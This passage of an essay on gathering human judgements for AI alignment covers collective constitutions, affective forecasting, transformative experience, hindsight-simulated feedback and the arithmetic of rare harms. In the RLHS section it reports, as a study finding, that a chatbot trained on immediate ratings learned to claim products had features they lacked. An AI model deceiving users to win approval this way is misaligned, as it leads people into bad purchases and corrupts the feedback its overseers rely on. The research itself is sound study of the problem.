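In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults for general statements instead. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

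To choose among these statements, the researchers divided participants into two groups based on how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities of agreement in the two groups. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the 0.723 needed for selection. This score gives the smaller group some protection, because a statement that group mostly rejects can't score highly, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

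The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in one that Anthropic had written. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well in tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

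Participants mostly agreed with one another. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. But as in the PRISM survey, people could endorse every good quality without choosing between them. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model, the same gap Clifford and colleagues found in lists of principles.

### What the two exercises cannot settle

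The table compares the exercises.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 1,002 adults in the United States |
| Task | Rank four responses to each prompt and give reasons | Propose general statements and vote on them |
| How input became rules | Researchers and a model drafted changes, and staff reviewed them | Researchers selected statements by a formula and reworded them |
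| Result | Changes to an existing document | A new constitution and a model trained on it |

The first exercise's 80% agreement is how often people's rankings matched a model's, while the second's 50% overlap is the share of ideas that two documents had in common. Because these figures measure different things, the higher one doesn't show that the public was happier with OpenAI's rules.

The exercises also can't show whether concrete cases lead to better rules than general statements, because the exercises differed in almost everything else. A fair test would randomly assign people from one population to rank responses or propose statements, and give the same researchers equal time to write rules from each. Other people from that population could then judge new cases, to test which set of rules better predicts their judgements. The original participants could also read both sets and say which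 they would want an AI system to follow. They might not choose the set that predicts better, since people may not endorse a rule that describes their choices accurately, such as one that favours overly long answers.

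## Should people judge an outcome before or after they have experienced it?

People can usually judge advice better once they know what it led to. But some harms can't be undone, so people have to judge them in advance, and one person's experience is a poor guide to rare harms.

The participants in OpenAI's public exercise ranked responses they had only read, as most people who train AI systems do. These ratings depend partly on predicted satisfaction, which is how satisfied a person expects to be with an outcome. Experienced satisfaction is how satisfied she is once it has happened. Someone who rents a flat an hour from work predicts how she will feel about the commute, and finds out how she does feel once she has moved in. The difference between predicted and experienced satisfaction is also separate from the description-experience gap.

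### How well do people predict their feelings?

People can usually tell whether an experience such as eating sushi will be pleasant or unpleasant, according to *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* (2020). They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. They tend to overestimate both, which psychologists call the impact bias.

*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people predicted feelings 0.55 standard deviations stronger than those they later reported. The table shows how this error depended on what researchers asked people to report after the event and when they asked.

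| Question after the event | Timing | Average overestimate (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | Later | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| How do you feel in general? | Immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| How do you feel about the event? | Later | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| How do you feel about the event? | Immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

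Asking people how they feel in general can get a very different answer from asking how they feel about a particular event. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their feelings in diaries before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday feelings were much the same as before, but they still felt intensely sad and angry when asked about the attacks.

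Levine and colleagues argue that some of the error in people's predictions of their feelings comes from misunderstanding the question. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel in general. When Levine and colleagues asked about a poor exam grade in this way, 63% of participants thought the question meant how they would feel when thinking about the grade, and they predicted stronger feelings than the other participants did. If researchers later ask how people feel without mentioning the grade, they are comparing these participants' predicted feelings about the grade with their actual feelings in general.

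Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, reply that the meta-analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. The dispute is mainly about whether people can accurately predict their feelings about the event itself. The table can't settle this, because the interval for questions asked later fits both accurate predictions and a large overestimate.

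Newer experiments have also found that people overestimate their feelings. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?* (2022), 42 people predicted an average positive feeling of 7.05 if someone accepted their offer, but reported 6.35 when it happened. In a second experiment with 96 people, the figures were 6.94 and 6.34. But *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) argues that it is too simple to say people generally get the intensity of their feelings wrong, because some studies find accurate predictions or underestimates.

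These errors don't always lead to bad choices. If a person overestimates how much she will enjoy two flats by the same amount, she will still pick the one she would enjoy more. She chooses wrongly only if she overestimates the other flat by so much more that she ranks it first.

### Paul's argument about transformative experiences

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't evaluate some experiences before having them. Her example is a one-time chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends have already become vampires and say it is wonderful, but you can't find out what it is like without becoming one yourself.

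Paul's main real example is having a first child. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, reconstruct her argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who wants to choose according to what her future life would be like has to put a value on living each option.
2. To do that, she has to imagine what living it would be like.
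3. Nobody can imagine certain experiences without having had them, and being a parent is one of these.
4. She therefore can't put a value on being a parent or compare it with remaining childless.

The experience may also change what she cares about most. Even if she could put a value on parenthood now, she might value it differently after the child was born, and it isn't obvious which judgement should count. In *Transformative choice discussion and replies*, Paul explains that the choice can't be rational if it rests on what the person thinks parenthood would be like for her. She suggests that it could rest on something else, such as whether the person wants to discover a new kind of life.

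One objection is that the third premise treats knowledge of an experience as all or nothing. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* argues that such knowledge comes in degrees. Someone who has looked after a niece for a month knows something about being a parent, and that may be enough for a rough comparison.

Another reply is that people can rely on those who have had the experience. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that it is generally reasonable to trust what others report about the value of their lives. She recognises that this testimony can mislead. Parents may be sincerely glad they had a child, perhaps because they love that child, even if their own lives are worse as a result.

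Paul accepts that testimony is useful but doubts that it is always enough. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, she points out that a person who refuses to become a vampire will be happy she refused, and one who accepts will be happy she accepted. If both choices lead to satisfaction, asking people afterwards can't show which was better. Harman's reply is more convincing when the experience leaves people's values mostly unchanged. For example, a person deciding whether to have knee surgery can learn a lot from patients who had it and those who declined it.

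Mathony and Messerli tested Paul's claim with the studies Levine and colleagues had collected. They reasoned that if transformative experiences were especially hard to imagine, people should make larger errors when predicting how happy they would be afterwards. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for other experiences. They conclude that Paul's main argument fails if happiness is a fair measure of what she has in mind.

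The test is weaker than this suggests. Only 4 studies, with 926 people, covered transformative experiences, while 44 covered other experiences. The statistical test also seems to treat each participant as separate evidence, which makes the comparison between such different sets of studies look too precise. And people might predict their happiness from what they know about others, without being able to imagine the experience. Mathony and Messerli acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

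### Rating advice before its consequences are known

The value of even ordinary advice from an AI system can depend on what happens later. A person who rates shopping advice immediately has to predict whether the product will suit her, and the advice itself influences that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a system for making people too optimistic.

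One proposed method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows raters simulated consequences before they give their ratings. In the main example, a customer needs a television with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three models. Only the chatbot can see each model's specifications.

During training, the language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and said which shop's service it preferred. In the usual version, it judged the service right after the conversation. In the hindsight version, it first learned whether the product it had bought met its requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train smaller models as chatbots.

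Each purchase received a value score from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

When one chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, its average satisfaction rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average value of purchases fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was 0.41 and the average value of purchases was 0.18.

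Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Each person used one chatbot in one of ten shopping scenarios and rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
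| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot led to much worse purchases. This is good evidence that people can miss serious faults in advice when they rate it immediately. The chatbots trained with hindsight also gave more truthful answers on general tests, even though their training covered only shopping.

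But the television purchases were imaginary, and participants only read whether the product had a feature that the researchers had told them to look for. The study therefore shows the benefit of checking facts before rating an answer, but it doesn't test whether people change their minds after living with a product. A rater who could look up the specifications during the conversation might have caught the same false claims.

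The training feedback also came from a language model instead of people. To check the model's judgments, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 74%.

### A field test with later ratings

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, studied people's later judgements of chatbot conversations in everyday use. Eight people spent two weeks with a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations with chatbots on subjects such as shopping, travel and homework. When they later opened an email that seemed related to a conversation, the extension prompted them to rate that conversation again.

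The participants rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it was no longer in force. Others revised their opinion upward, including one who rated an answer as more accurate and relevant after consulting several papers for a school project.

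These results suggest that people do reconsider AI advice, but the evidence is only exploratory. The fall in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of five qualities tested. The study had no group that rated the answers again without a chance to use them, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the advice's consequences. A related email doesn't prove that someone had acted on the advice.

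### The limits of waiting

Waiting for real consequences is slow and expensive, and some of them arrive long after a developer needs the rating. Liang and colleagues' mathematical analysis indicates how much a rater can miss by stopping early. Suppose each step into the future matters γ times as much as the one before. After N steps, the consequences she hasn't seen can account for at most

γ^(N + 1)

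of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With γ = 0.9, that is about 0.5% after 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, it is still 60%. Early ratings are therefore least reliable for advice with lasting effects, such as advice about a career or a pension.

People can also be satisfied later with a bad outcome, because they get used to many things. Someone who takes a poor job on an AI system's advice may be content after two years, although she would have been happier in the job she turned down. People adapt less to some conditions. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* names mental illness and chronic pain as problems whose importance people probably underestimate. An AI system may also change the preferences by which people later judge it, as the study of people who talked to one for 28 days suggested.

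A rater who sees only the result of her own choice may not know what she missed. One chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with the adjustable racks she needed, although a $770 model had them too. Learning that the dishwasher she bought had the racks would not have revealed that the cheaper one did too. Liang and colleagues present the case as a failure of their method, which in this version gave no information about the other products.

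Luck is another problem with judging afterwards. If a treatment helps 90 out of 100 patients, recommending it may be good advice, but the other 10 may rate it badly. Averaging over many patients reduces this problem, but following one patient for longer does not.

Nobody should have to suffer a serious harm, such as taking a dangerous dose of a drug, to find out whether a chatbot's advice was sound. Simulated consequences avoid this danger, but the simulation can be wrong. Random errors may do limited damage. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, the average value of purchases fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but remained positive. They also point out that a chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating if the simulator doesn't rely on its claims. But if the simulator consistently overlooks some kind of harm, the training will overlook it too.

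### Harms that most raters never see

Suppose 1% of a system's conversations go badly. If conversations are independent, the probability that a person who sees 20 of them sees no bad one is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

She would need to see 299 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. The same small-sample problem arises with gambles.

Asking more people doesn't necessarily solve it. Imagine that system A's ordinary conversations are worth 1 point more than system B's, but 1% of A's conversations cause a loss of 500 points relative to B's. On average, A is worse by about 4 points:

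0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 500 = −4.01.

If 1,000 people each try 20 conversations with both systems, about 820 will see only A's advantage and prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score would be about 1.5 higher than B's. Comparing single conversations would make the error larger, since A would win 99% of the time. The comparisons record which conversation was better but not by how much.

Two remedies follow from this arithmetic and from research on risky choice. The experiments by Liang and colleagues did not test either remedy, because bad purchases were common in their shopping task. Simulating one outcome per conversation would also miss most harms that occur 1% of the time.

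The first remedy is to show raters extra harmful cases and correct for their frequency when averaging the ratings. A developer could give each rater 10 harmful conversations and 10 ordinary ones. Each harmful conversation would then count 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 times in the average, and each ordinary one 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 times. In the example, this gives the correct average of −4.01 instead of the unweighted −249.5.

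The developer should make this correction in the calculation rather than expect raters to make it in their heads. Hertwig and Wulff describe a mere-presentation effect, in which showing or describing an event can give it too much influence on people's judgements. Someone who has just read ten disastrous conversations will probably find it hard to treat them as 1% of all conversations.

The rating scale also has to allow for very bad outcomes. Suppose raters give ordinary conversations an average of 4.5 out of 5 and harmful ones the minimum of 1. After the correction, the system's average is about 4.47, so it would still score higher than a harmless system with an average of 4.4. Raters would need to judge how serious each harm is, for example by comparing it with a known loss. The method requires a good estimate of how often the harm occurs, and it can't help with harms that the developer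 hasn't discovered.

The second remedy is to state the rate alongside the sample. Before someone tries the system, the developer could tell her that 1 in 100 conversations leads to a certain harm, and that most people who try 20 will see none. This prepares her for a safe run that might otherwise reassure her. Like other warnings, the figure will probably have more effect if it comes before any safe experience. But people often overweight small stated probabilities, so she may still misjudge the risk when given both the rate and a sample. A developer who knows a harm's rate and severity can calculate the average harm per conversation without relying on raters' overall impressions.
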